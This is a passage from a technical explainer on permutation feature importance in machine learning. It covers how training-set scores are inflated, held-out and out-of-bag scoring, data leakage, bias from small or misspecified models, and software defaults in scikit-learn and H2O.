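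Partial dependence can miss a predictor that acts through an interaction. In their 2025 simulation, Khan and colleagues gave $X_1$ a slope of 2 when a binary variable was 0 and −2 when it was 1, with equal probability. The slopes average to zero, so the partial dependence curve of the true conditional mean is flat, although the population importance of $X_1$ is 8. The mean absolute SHAP value stays above zero because it averages the absolute values of the rows' contributions.

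SHAP importance has a different problem when people read it as a statement about the data. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023) simulated forests of 400 classification trees on data where at most one predictor, with two categories, affected the outcome. The SHAP scores still favoured useless predictors with many distinct values, though less strongly than impurity importance did. These scores may accurately describe the forest, because its trees do split on those predictors, but they don't show that the predictors matter in the population. Molnar similarly notes that SHAP importance shows an effect for features a model uses to overfit, while their expected permutation importance on unseen data is around zero.

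For this reason it helps to report both kinds of score. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026), a study of what determines the sizes of galaxies, reports a random forest's mean absolute SHAP values over a validation fold and its permutation importance on held-out folds, and treats them as different notions of importance. A large SHAP value and a held-out score near zero suggest that the model uses a column that doesn't help it predict.

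### From the model to the population

A held-out score still describes one model, so a model of the wrong form can miss a predictor that matters in the population. In a 2025 simulation, Khan and colleagues fitted an additive model, which cannot represent the interaction described above. Its held-out score for $X_1$ stayed close to zero at every training size, up to 50,000 rows.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's importance without reference to any fitted model. They compare the best possible predictions from all the features with the best possible from all but that one. This removal importance is on a different scale from permutation importance. Khan and colleagues show that, for an additive relation with independent predictors, permutation importance is exactly twice removal importance.

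Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out when the removal score of a fitted model matches the population value. Let $f$ be the true conditional mean and $\hat{f}$ the fitted model, and let the subscript $-j$ mark the versions without predictor $j$. Under squared error,

$$\text{fitted importance} - \text{population value} = \|\hat{f}_{-j} - f_{-j}\|^2 - \|\hat{f} - f\|^2,$$

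where each double-barred quantity is the average squared distance between two functions over the population. If the full model misses its target by 0.5 and the reduced model misses by 0.3, the fitted importance is 0.2 too low. Two poor models can still give the right answer if they are equally poor.

To get matching confidence intervals as well, Zhao and Williamson require both distances, before squaring, to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At 10,000 rows, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, which equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, the scale of sampling error. If a model learns faster than this, its squared distance is negligible beside sampling error. In their simulations, the two kinds of importance agreed most closely when the learner suited the true relation. In data on how well an antibody neutralises HIV-1, both methods ranked the same three groups of features among the highest.

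Neither kind of importance shows that a predictor causes the outcome. The LMU slides describe a model that predicts a disease from a symptom, where changing the symptom would not change the disease. Khan and colleagues give population importance a causal interpretation, but only under strong assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor affects both the predictor and the outcome.

### Can a large sample replace the split?

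Fisher and colleagues defend, on theoretical grounds, scoring a model on its own training rows. They argue that splitting the sample is "not strictly necessary", depending on the sample size and on how complex the class of candidate models is. Their defence relies on a bound that holds for every model in the class at once, so the bound covers whichever model the fitting procedure picks, even if it was picked using the same rows.

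The covering number $N$ measures the complexity of a model class. It is the length of the shortest list of reference models that covers the class, meaning that every model in the class has a loss within $r$, on average, of the loss of some model on the list, whatever the distribution of the data. The list is short when the models in the class are very similar and enormous when the class is flexible.

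Their Theorem 5 concerns the ratio form of importance and assumes bounded losses. For a class with a finite number of models $N$, the margin can be as small as we like. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no model's ratio on the sample then differs from its population ratio by more than about

$$\frac{S}{b} - \frac{S - B\sqrt{\log(4N/\delta)/n}}{b + B\sqrt{\log(4N/\delta)/(2n)}}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss on one row, $S$ is the largest possible permuted error and $b$ is a lower limit on the baseline error. The number of models enters the bound only through its logarithm, so a class can be large without making the bound useless.

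Suppose a scorecard predicts yes or no by adding up weighted answers, and each weight can take one of ten values. Six weights allow a million scorecards. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and assume that every card gets at least 20% of the sample wrong. The importance ratio then lies between 0 and 5. At 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits on the error in the ratio:

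| Rows | One card fixed in advance | Six weights ($10^6$ cards) | 100 weights ($10^{100}$ cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 2.07 | 4.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The limits shrink towards zero, as the theorem requires. But with 1,000 rows, even a card fixed in advance, which cannot overfit, has a limit of 1.22. That is larger than the gap between no reliance and a doubled error. Fisher and colleagues call the confidence intervals from their finite-sample results "impractically large", which they attribute to their weak assumptions. They use the results only to argue that in-sample estimates are sensible, and they measure sampling variability with the bootstrap, which resamples the rows.

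Khan and colleagues object that the argument requires the analyst to know the class of functions beforehand. Otherwise, they write, the sample size that would work without splitting is "impossible to guess", so they recommend splitting. Their objection is strongest for learners that can reproduce any set of outcomes. The range of functions these learners can fit grows with the data, so extra rows don't make the bound useful. For a regression with ten coefficients and 10,000 rows, Fisher and colleagues' argument is stronger, because the inflation is negligible.

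Williamson and colleagues face the same limit with removal importance. When they fit and evaluate on the same rows, their proof needs a condition they call "limited complexity". Zhao and Williamson note that cross-fitting, which scores each row with a model fitted without that row, removes the need for such restrictions on the learner.

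## Checking whether a model's importance scores are inflated

An analyst with some held-out rows can calculate the inflation by subtracting the held-out score from the training score, instead of guessing it from the sample size. Both scores can come from one fitted model.

### The comparison

1. Add a few columns of random numbers to the table, then split the rows into a training set and a held-out set.
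2. Fit the model to the training rows and compute its error on both sets.
3. Compute permutation importance on both sets, with the same loss and the same number of shuffles.
4. Plot each predictor's two scores side by side on one scale, and see where the random columns fall.

The random columns serve as a baseline because they are known to have no real predictive value. They have to be in the table before the model is fitted, since a model can only use a column to memorise noise if it was trained on that column.

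The inflation of any one score is rarely larger than the gap between the training and held-out errors from step 2, because the optimism on shuffled rows reduces the inflation and is rarely negative. If the gap is close to zero, there is usually little inflation. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean large inflation, because most of the optimism can remain after a single column is shuffled. In the least-squares example with 10 predictors and 100 rows, the error gap is 0.23, but a null predictor's score is inflated by only 0.02.

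Accuracy can hide inflation that a loss based on probabilities would reveal. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class of a training row a probability of 0.9, and shuffling a random column lowers this to 0.6. The predicted class is still correct, so the accuracy doesn't change, but the squared error of the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.16. According to scikit-learn's user guide, different metrics can also lead to very different importances, particularly when one class is much rarer than the other. For comparing importances on training and held-out data, the difference between the shuffled and original losses is more suitable than their ratio, which memorisation inflates even more.

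It helps to check which rows the software uses. The Python toolbox PiML uses the training data and a single shuffle by default, according to PiML's *PFI (Permutation Feature Importance)*. Someone who accepts these defaults gets training scores with no indication of how much they vary between shuffles.

That variation is useful on held-out rows. In its diabetes example, scikit-learn shuffles each column 30 times and lists only the predictors whose average score is more than two standard deviations above zero. It uses the standard deviation across shuffles rather than the standard error, which would divide it by √30. This is sensible for a null predictor that is independent of the other columns, because the column's original order in the held-out rows is just one more random order. The baseline error therefore varies as much as the error after any one shuffle, and extra shuffles don't reduce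 that variation. If the errors are roughly normal, about 3 in 100 such predictors pass this rule with 30 shuffles, and about 9 in 100 with the default of five.

The argument fails on the training rows because the model was fitted to the column's original order there. On either set, the spread across shuffles reflects only one fitted model and one set of rows, so it doesn't show how the scores would change after a refit.

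### Reading the plot

A predictor that scores high on the training rows and near zero on the held-out rows has probably helped the model fit noise. scikit-learn's guide suggests that such features might cause the model to overfit. But dropping the column may not help much, because a flexible model can often fit the same noise through the remaining columns. The predictor may also have a small real effect. For example, if its true coefficient is 0.1 and the least-squares estimate is 0.3, the training score is 0.18 and the expected held-out score is 0.06, so most of the training score comes from noise.

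If a feature has similar importance scores on training and held-out data, the inflation is small relative to the score. This is weak evidence that the model as a whole is not overfitted, because a strong predictor's scores can be similar on both sets even in a badly overfitted model. The scores of weak predictors and random columns are more informative.

When a predictor scores low on both sets, the model makes little use of that column by itself, but the column may still contain a lot of information about the outcome. In scikit-learn's example, a random forest is fitted to breast cancer data with strongly correlated measurements. Shuffling any one of them barely reduces performance because the model still has the others, so the scores could be misread as showing that none of the measurements matters. A poor model can also leave a useful predictor unused, so the held-out error is worth checking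 first.

Scores are less commonly higher on the held-out rows than on the training rows. When they are, the model may have underestimated a real effect, or it may have memorised whole rows, as in the nearest-neighbour example with 100 predictors. A small held-out set can also produce higher scores by chance. If many predictors show the pattern, the two sets of rows may differ. For a linear model with independent predictors, a predictor whose variance is 1.5 times as large in the held-out rows gets a held-out score 1.5 times as large, even though the model is the same. Splitting by date or by hospital can easily create such a difference.

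### Random columns in the Titanic data

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* applies most of this procedure to a model that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The example adds two random columns to the data. One of them, `random_num`, has a different value for every passenger, and the other, `random_cat`, has three possible values. The data cover 1,309 passengers, and the example holds out a quarter of them, or 328.

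A random forest with fully grown trees has an accuracy of 1.000 on the training rows and 0.814 on the test rows. Each tree trains on a resample that includes about 63% of the rows and keeps splitting until it fits them, which is always possible here because `random_num` has a different value for every passenger. Most of the trees have therefore trained on a typical training row and classify it correctly. The forest would get nearly every training row right even if the outcomes were pure noise, so this gap in accuracy can't show how well the forest predicts or which columns it used to memorise the training rows.

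The importance scores on the training and test rows both measure the drop in accuracy, using 10 shuffles. On the test rows, sex and passenger class are the most important predictors, and both random columns score close to zero. On the training rows, both random columns rank much higher. According to scikit-learn, this difference confirms that the forest has enough capacity to overfit using the random columns.

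The example then refits the forest with at least 20 training rows in every leaf, so that no leaf can fit a single passenger. Training accuracy falls to 0.810 and test accuracy rises to 0.832. The random columns score lower than before on both sets, and the conclusions about the other predictors still hold. Because training accuracy no longer exceeds test accuracy, the importance scores can hardly be inflated.

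The restricted forest classified six more passengers correctly, 273 instead of 267, which raised accuracy from 0.814 to 0.832. A different split could easily reverse this, so these numbers are not enough to conclude that the restricted forest predicts better.

### Why one random column is a poor cut-off

The common shortcut of keeping every predictor that scores higher than a random column keeps half of the null predictors on average, because a null predictor of the same kind is as likely to score above the random column as below it. Using several random columns is better. If the cut-off is the highest score among nine random columns, a null predictor passes about one time in ten. Formal tests of zero importance develop the same idea.

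These odds assume that the model can overfit the random column as easily as the predictor being judged. With trees, that depends on how many distinct values a column has. Each tree in the Titanic forest has hundreds of possible split points on `random_num`, two on `random_cat` and only one on sex. The tree picks the split that best separates the outcomes, and the best of several hundred useless splits will usually fit the noise better than a single useless split. *TRIP* (2025), a paper on diagnosing biased importance scores, describes how scores based on splits favour features with many possible splits as a result.

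On training rows, tree models inflate permutation importance unevenly, which should favour columns with many distinct values. Scikit-learn's guide states that permutation importance does not have this bias, which is right for held-out rows.

So `random_num` is too strict a benchmark for sex or passenger class on the training rows. A yes/no predictor with a modest real effect could score below it, and an analyst might discard the predictor. `random_cat` is too lenient a benchmark for age or fare, because a continuous null predictor could easily score above it. This hardly matters for least squares, where a null yes/no column and a null continuous column get about the same training score on average if neither is correlated with the other predictors.

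One remedy is to add a shuffled copy of each real column before fitting. The copy has the same values in the same proportions, but no relation to the outcome. Adding the copies doubles the number of columns, which increases the inflation that the analyst is trying to measure. For least squares with 100 rows and a noise variance of 1, going from 10 predictors to 20 raises the inflation of each score from 0.023 to 0.026. With fewer rows the increase would be larger. A shuffled copy also has no relation to the other predictors, so it sets too low a threshold for a null predictor that is correlated with useful ones.

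### A model of pure noise

Molnar (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, generated 200 rows with 50 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. He fitted a support vector machine, a flexible method that bases its predictions on how similar a new row is to the training rows. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training rows and 0.82 on 200 new ones, which is slightly worse than the 0.78 he would have got by always predicting the true mean of zero.

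On the training rows, many of the 50 features had importance ratios well above 1. On the new rows, the ratios were close to 1. Molnar names the feature with the highest training score as X20 in the book's PDF of February 2019 and as X42 in a web copy, *Feature Importance*. The model's errors in the two copies are identical to two decimals, so the data and the model are probably the same and only the shuffles differ. Multiplying each ratio by the baseline error gives the difference form.

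| Copy | Top feature | Ratio, training rows | Ratio, new rows | Difference, training rows | Difference, new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | X20 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Web | X42 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

For X42, the ratio makes the gap between the two sets look larger than it is. Shuffling raises the error by 21% on the training rows and by 4% on the new rows, about a fivefold difference, but the absolute increases are 0.06 and 0.03. Much of the contrast in percentages comes from the low training baseline error of 0.29. The 0.03 increase on the new rows is due to chance. The training scores in the table are also the highest of 50, so they exaggerate what a typical null feature gets.

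The error gap of 0.53 is many times larger than the inflation in any one feature's importance score here. The model memorised its training outcomes using all 50 features together, so shuffling one of them removed only a small part of that fit.

Molnar wrote at the time that the choice between training and test data needed a more thorough examination than this example, and later dropped the example from the third edition of the book.

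### Good, overfitted and underfitted models

Dankers varied the quality of the fit on purpose. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. Deeper trees and smaller leaves made it overfit, and the opposite settings made it underfit. In the simulated data, the yes/no outcome depended on the score

$$z = 1 + 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + 4x_4,$$

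with independent standard normal predictors, so the correct order of importance is $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$. The well-tuned and the overfitted models both gave this order on training and test rows.

The underfitted model had lower scores, with ratios of up to about 1.8 on the training rows and 1.6 on the test rows. On the test rows, $x_1$ ranked last, below $x_3$, even though $x_3$ has half its coefficient. On the training rows, $x_3$ correctly ranked last. So when the two orders differ, the training order isn't always the wrong one. When Dankers gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9, the order differed between training and test rows for the well-tuned and overfitted models, but only among predictors with ratios close to 1.

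The order changed much more in IBM's sample data on employee attrition, which has 1,470 rows. Dankers used 11 variables to predict whether an employee leaves.

| Fit | Most important on training rows | Most important on test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Overtime | Overtime |
| Overfitted | Overtime | Distance from home |
| Underfitted | Work-life balance | Overtime |

With the well-tuned model, the four least important predictors were also the same, in the same order, on the training and test rows. With the overfitted model, distance from home ranked fourth on the training rows but first on the test rows. With the underfitted model, work-life balance went from first on the training rows to last on the test rows, and overtime went from eighth to first.

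Dankers concludes that the choice of data matters little for a well-calibrated model, and that disagreement between the training and held-out results can be a sign of overfitting or underfitting. The underfitted attrition model is weak evidence for the second conclusion. Its ratios all lie between 0.9 and 1.2, so the predictors are nearly tied and small random changes in the scores can reorder them. A ranking doesn't show how close the scores are, which is a good reason to plot the scores themselves.

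Dankers reports one fit for each setting, with no repeated splits, and does not give the number of rows in the simulated data. The Titanic and random-outcome examples also rest on a single split or a single pair of samples. These examples show that inflation can occur and that the comparison can reveal it, but not how large the inflation usually is or whether a particular change in the feature ranking would happen again with other rows. Estimating the average inflation takes many data sets and many refits, as in the simulation by Khan and colleagues.

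## Computing importance on one validation set

The simplest way to remove the inflation is to score the model on rows that were not used to fit it, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends. A single split is enough if the training part is large enough to produce a good model and the validation rows are not used in any modelling decision.

### The procedure

1. Split the rows at random into a training part and a validation set.
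2. Use only the training part to select predictors, fill in missing values, encode categories, tune settings and fit the model. Don't change the model after that.
3. Compute the baseline error on the validation rows, and compare it with the error of a trivial prediction, such as the average outcome in the training part.
4. Shuffle each predictor in turn within the validation rows, several times, and average the permuted errors. If preprocessing turns a predictor into several columns, shuffle the original column so that they all move together.
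5. Subtract the baseline error, and keep the result even if it is negative.

Step 3 helps avoid interpreting importance scores from a model that predicts badly. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the model has an R² of 0.356 on the validation rows. Predicting the average outcome for every row would give an R² of about zero.

The number of shuffles in step 4 depends on the number of rows. In their 2025 simulations, Khan and colleagues shuffled once when the sample had more than 5,000 rows and averaged ten shuffles when it was smaller. The all-pairs estimate needs no shuffling, but the number of predictions it requires grows with the square of the number of rows, as *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) points out. With 1,000 validation rows, it needs 999,000 predictions for each predictor, compared with 10,000 for ten shuffles.

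Fisher and colleagues also give a faster estimate that needs only one prediction per row. It cuts the table in half and swaps the predictor's values between the halves, so no row keeps its own value. The rows have to be in random order first. The courier table from the first section is sorted by distance, so swapping its halves without shuffling it gives every short trip a long distance and every long trip a short one. The importance of distance then comes out at 28, compared with 21.6 from all pairs.

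### Why the score is right on average

Once the model is fixed, each validation row is a new draw from the population, so the average loss over the validation rows is an unbiased estimate of the baseline error, which is the model's expected loss. The same reasoning applies to the permuted error. When row 12 receives row 40's predictor value, that value is an independent draw from the predictor's distribution because the two rows are independent.

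The rows that a random shuffle leaves in place still make the score slightly too low. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) prove in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* that multiplying the average over random shuffles by $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of rows scored, removes this bias exactly. For the courier table, the average over all shuffles is 18, and 18 × 6/5 gives the 21.6 obtained from all pairs. With 100 validation rows, the correction is about 1%.

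Fumagalli and colleagues also show that the variance of the all-pairs score shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Extra shuffles bring the average closer to the all-pairs score, but they can't remove the error that comes from a small validation set. Suppose a predictor has a true coefficient of 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and a linear model has learned the relation perfectly. The expected score is 0.50. Even with unlimited shuffling, the score's standard deviation across validation sets is about 0.12 with 100 rows and about 0.22 with 30 rows.

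All of this concerns the predictor's importance to one particular model, which can still be far from its population importance.

### Why small training sets understate real predictors

For a linear model, the expected held-out score is $2\hat\beta_j\beta_j$, twice the product of the estimated and true coefficients. A learner that shrinks its estimates and finds only half of a slope will therefore report half of the importance. The 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues gives the general form of this shortfall, which is

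$$\delta_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X_{(j)}) - f(X)\big)\big(f(X_{(j)}) - \bar f(X_{(j)})\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the true conditional mean, $X_{(j)}$ is the row after the shuffle and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over many training sets. The first factor is the change in the true mean when the predictor's value changes. The second is the amount by which a typical fitted model misses the true mean at the new value. If the model is too timid, the two tend to have the same sign and the product is positive. (Their equation adds this term to the population importance, but the numbers in their table only fit if it is subtracted.)

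This makes permutation importance quite sensitive to the quality of the model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in permutation importance depends linearly on the model's error if the shuffled rows stay within the range of the data. Removal importance, which compares models with and without the predictor, is less sensitive. If a linear model estimates a slope at 90% of its true value, the permutation importance is 10% too low. The removal importance is only 1% too low if the smaller model is perfect, because the error in the slope is squared.

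The 2023 paper by Khan and colleagues measured the shortfall in a second simulation. It had the same numbers of useful and null predictors and the same training sizes as their 2025 one, with a noise variance of 1 and 200 simulated data sets. They fitted three models:

- an "oracle" regression with the correct terms and none of the null predictors,
- an additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per predictor,
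- XGBoost.

The table shows how far the average held-out score was from the population importance for two predictors. $X_4$ acts through a cubic curve and has a population importance of 48.8. $U_1$ acts only through its product with another predictor, $U_2$, and has a population importance of 3.1.

| Predictor | Model | 50 rows | 500 rows | 5,000 rows | 50,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_4$ | Oracle | 0% | +2% | −1% | 0% |
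| $X_4$ | Additive | −34% | −3% | −4% | −3% |
| $X_4$ | XGBoost | −55% | −18% | −5% | −1% |
| $U_1$ | Oracle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $U_1$ | Additive | −104% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| $U_1$ | XGBoost | −103% | −93% | −57% | −20% |

The oracle scores are accurate even at 50 rows, so a small validation set doesn't by itself bias the score. But the oracle has an unfair advantage because it leaves out the null predictors. XGBoost's baseline error was 37 times the noise variance at 50 rows, 10 times at 500, 3 times at 5,000 and 1.5 times at 50,000. Its scores approach the population values as this error falls.

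At 500 rows the additive model is much closer than XGBoost on $X_4$, because a smooth curve needs less data than many small trees. The additive model doesn't detect $U_1$ at any sample size, because it can't represent interactions. A shortfall of more than 100% means that the average score was slightly negative, so a real predictor can look like a null one when the model hasn't learned it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that a score of zero implies no association with the outcome, but only for a model that is optimal under cross-entropy loss and a predictor that is independent of the others.

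The importance estimate for another interacting predictor, the binary variable $C_1$, was still 24% too low under XGBoost at 50,000 rows. The estimate for $X_1$, whose slope depends on $C_1$, was 77% too low. $X_1$ was also correlated with several other predictors in this simulation, so we can't attribute its error to the interaction alone.

The 2025 version separates the two causes by including a scenario in which all predictors are independent. $X_1$ and $X_5$ both have a population importance of 8, but $X_5$ has a simple linear effect.

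| Training rows | XGBoost score of $X_5$ | XGBoost score of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.19 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 6.68 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 4.39 |
| 5,000 | 7.81 | 6.79 |
| 50,000 | 8.07 | 7.90 |

With 500 training rows, the scores of two equally important predictors differ by a factor of two. The interaction only delays learning, and the gap nearly closes by 50,000 rows. The much larger shortfall of $X_1$ in the 2023 simulation therefore came mostly from correlation. An analyst with a few hundred rows and a flexible model should take a low score to mean that the model didn't learn to use the predictor, particularly if the predictor might work through an interaction.

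### Choosing the size of the split

Khan and colleagues recommend training on two thirds of the rows and validating on the remaining third. They report that the size of the validation set has little effect on the estimate and that the size of the training set matters more. They concluded this after replacing the validation set with a very large one and finding that the bias persisted.

This evidence concerns only bias. An average over 200 simulated data sets doesn't show how much individual scores vary, and an analyst with one data set gets only one of those scores. The simulations also didn't test any split other than two-thirds.

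The 2025 numbers allow a rough comparison of ways to split 1,500 rows when estimating the importance of $X_5$. The average score is 1.32 too low with 500 training rows and 0.75 too low with 1,000. If what XGBoost learned about $X_5$ is treated as a straight line, the standard deviation of the score across validation sets is about 0.7 with 500 validation rows and 0.5 with 1,000. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 1.4 when training on 500 rows and 1.0 when training on 1,000, so the second split is better here. Training on 1,350 rows would leave only 150 for validation and raise the standard deviation to about 1.2, which would make the typical error larger than 1.0 even if the extra training rows removed the bias completely.

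The best fraction to hold out depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 rows, holding out a tenth gives a validation set of 10,000 rows, and the scatter in the score of $X_5$ would be only about 0.12. Holding out a third would leave fewer rows for training, with very little gain. If the model has the right form and only a few coefficients, the bias is small for any size of training set, so the analyst can use a larger validation set.

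### When the validation rows are no longer held out

The argument for an unbiased score assumes that nothing about the model depends on the validation rows. People commonly break this assumption, often before they split the data. Two recent benchmarks measured how much common mistakes of this kind, known as data leakage, inflate a classifier's measured performance. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on eight data sets, and Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 data sets. Both report the change in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Neither measured permutation importance, but their results show which mistakes matter.

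| Mistake | Rise in AUC × 100, Sharma | Rise in AUC × 100, Roth | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of ten configurations on the scoring rows | not tested | 4.0 | Tune inside the training part |
| Early stopping on the scoring rows | not tested | 0.8 | Take the stopping rows from the training part |
| Replacing categories by their average outcome over all rows | 2.4 | 2.1 | Compute the averages on training rows |
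| Selecting predictors on all rows | 1.9 | 1.8 with more than one predictor per ten rows | Split first, then select |
| Copies of scoring rows in the training part | 1.5 | larger for more flexible models | Keep copies on the same side |
| Random split of rows with a real time trend | not tested | 2.3 | Validate on later rows |
| Scaling on all rows | 0.0 | 0.0 | Scale using training rows |

**Tuning and early stopping.** Early stopping means adding trees to a boosted model until its error on some watched rows stops falling. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) classifies rows used for this, or for tuning, as development data. Suppose ten equally good models have spurious coefficients that differ by chance. The model with the lowest validation error tends to be the one whose spurious coefficients match chance patterns in the validation rows. Such a match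 also pushes a null predictor's importance score above zero.

Part of Roth's 4.0 is a real improvement, because he compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random. The gap was still 3.9 on samples of 10,000 rows, and he attributes this gap to real differences between the configurations.

The usual remedy is cross-validation within the training part. The analyst divides the training rows into, say, five folds, fits each configuration on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for scoring. With 20 configurations this takes 100 fits, plus one to refit the winner on the whole training part. The validation set then has no influence on the choice of configuration. But if the analyst later drops the predictors with low importance scores and refits, the validation rows have helped to choose the new model, and its error on them is no longer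 an unbiased estimate of its error on new data.

Selecting predictors before the split is a mistake that can give pure noise a positive held-out score. Suppose a dataset has 300 rows, an outcome that is pure noise with variance 1, and 1,000 columns of random numbers. The analyst computes each column's correlation with the outcome over all 300 rows and keeps the strongest. A random column's correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.058, but the strongest of 1,000 is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, at 0.20.

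Now the analyst splits the rows, 200 for training and 100 for validation, and fits a straight line. The chance correlation belongs to the 300 rows as a whole, so both parts show it on average. The model learns a slope of about 0.2 from the training part, and the validation rows really do have a slope of about 0.2. The held-out score is twice the product of the two slopes, or roughly 0.08. More exactly, its average is

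$$\frac{2(z^2 - 1)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the total number of rows and $z$ is the column's correlation in standard deviations. With $z = 3.4$ and 300 rows this is 0.07, the same as for a real predictor with a coefficient of 0.19. For a column that nobody selected, $z^2$ averages 1 and the expected score is zero. If the analyst selects on the 200 training rows only, the chosen column still has a spurious slope there, but its slope in the validation rows averages zero and so does its score.

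The formula also shows that the mistake is harmless when there are enough rows. With 30,000 rows, the same search through 1,000 columns would give a score of only 0.0007. Roth likewise found that the effect was negligible at typical numbers of predictors but clear when there were many predictors relative to rows. Sharma added at least 150 noise columns to each data set and found a small effect for random forests (0.7) and a larger one for logistic regression and nearest neighbours (about 2.5 each).

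**Preprocessing that uses the outcome.** Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its rows. If the average includes the row's own outcome, the encoded column contains part of the outcome. Suppose the outcome again has variance 1 and the postcode is irrelevant, with five rows in each postcode. Each row's outcome then has a weight of 1/5 in its own encoded value. The encoded column has variance 1/5 and a covariance of 1/5 with the outcome, so a regression gives it a slope of 1. If the analyst encodes all the rows before splitting, the validation rows show the same slope, and the irrelevant postcode gets a held-out score of 2/5. With $c$ rows per category, the score would be $2/c$.

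Sharma's experiment shows the same dependence on category size. For logistic regression, encoding a random category by its average outcome over all rows raised the AUC by 5.9 points with about two rows per category, 2.9 with five and 0.6 with fifty. In the correct version, the validation rows receive category averages computed from the training rows. Sharma also leaves each training row's own outcome out of its average. Otherwise the model learns to rely on a column that will be useless on new rows, and it predicts less accurately even though the validation score is accurate.

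Steps that ignore the outcome, such as scaling a column or filling missing values with its median, made almost no difference in either benchmark. Fitting every step on the training rows and applying it unchanged to the validation rows is still simplest, because the analyst then doesn't have to decide which steps are safe.

**Duplicates and groups.** A validation row with a copy in the training part acts as a training row. If a share $q$ of the validation rows have copies, the score is $q$ times the training score plus $1-q$ times the held-out score. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example with two predictors, the null predictor had a training score of 2 and a held-out score of zero, so it would score 0.2 if 10% of the validation rows were copies. Copies affect flexible models most. Sharma found that exact copies of a fifth of the test rows raised the AUC by 2.6 points for random forests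 and by 0.7 for logistic regression.

Rows from the same person or machine are near-copies, so removing exact duplicates doesn't catch them. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 30 people and 20 short brain recordings from each. A classifier gets 97.0% of the recordings right when a random split scatters each person's recordings over both sides, and 71.0% when it is tested on people it has never seen. With the random split, any column that helps to identify a person can look important. Keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split avoids this.

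Repeated recordings from the same people also reduce the amount of information in the validation set. Ten people with 20 recordings each count as roughly ten independent units for a claim about new people, even if the scatter over the 200 rows looks narrow. The split should imitate what will be new when the model is in use, so if the model will only make predictions for people it already knows, a split within each person can be the right one.

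A random split of dated rows lets the model train on rows that come after some of the validation rows. Roth found an average effect of 2.3 points on 14 data sets with real timestamps, and close to none on data sets without a real time trend. Validating on the latest rows fixes this, but the predictors' spread may have changed since the training period, which also changes their importance scores.

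### Negative scores

A null predictor's held-out importance scores scatter around zero, so about half are negative. Analysts and software sometimes drop these negative scores or set them to zero, which reintroduces an upward bias that the split had removed.

H2O, a machine-learning platform, defines importance as the absolute difference between the metric after the shuffle and the metric before it, according to its documentation page *Permutation Variable Importance*. A null predictor therefore gets positive importance even when shuffling it improves the metric by chance. The least-squares table includes a null column with an estimated coefficient of 0.3. With a noise variance of 1, 100 validation rows and a single shuffle, which is H2O's default, that column's signed score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.085, but its absolute value averages 0.07. More shuffles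 don't remove this bias if the software takes the absolute value of each run before averaging. Setting negative scores to zero is less harmful, but it still leaves an average of about 0.03.

Taking the absolute value also hides useful warnings. In the same table, the fit with the wrong sign has an expected held-out score of −0.10, which H2O would report as +0.10, as if the predictor were modestly useful. Fisher and colleagues show that when a model does better with a predictor scrambled, in many cases another model in the same class doesn't rely on that predictor and predicts at least as well. A clearly negative score is therefore a reason to revisit the model.

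Signed scores also give a rough idea of the noise. If the null predictors scatter evenly around zero, the most negative scores indicate how far above zero a null predictor could land by chance. If the lowest scores are −0.05 and −0.04, for example, a score of +0.04 is only weak evidence that a predictor matters.

H2O users can avoid the problem by computing the metric themselves before and after the shuffle. They should also check which rows they pass to the function, because H2O's documentation allows either training or test data, and its examples score the model on the data used to fit it. By default the function samples at most 10,000 rows, so a validation set larger than that doesn't reduce the noise unless the user changes the setting.

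## Using out-of-bag rows in random forests

Holding out a validation set leaves fewer rows for training. A random forest can avoid this because each tree trains on a resample of the table, and the rows left out of that resample can be used for scoring.

### How resampling leaves rows out

In Breiman's forests, each tree draws $n$ rows with replacement from a table of $n$ rows. A given row misses one draw with probability $1 - 1/n$ and all $n$ draws with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which is about 0.368 unless the table is tiny. With 1,000 rows, a tree trains on about 632 different rows, some of them more than once, and the other 368 or so are out-of-bag. The R package randomForestSRC leaves out the same proportion by drawing 63.2% of the rows without replacement, according to its manual, *Fast Unified Random Forests for Survival, Regression, and Classification (RF-SRC)*, by Ishwaran and Kogalur.

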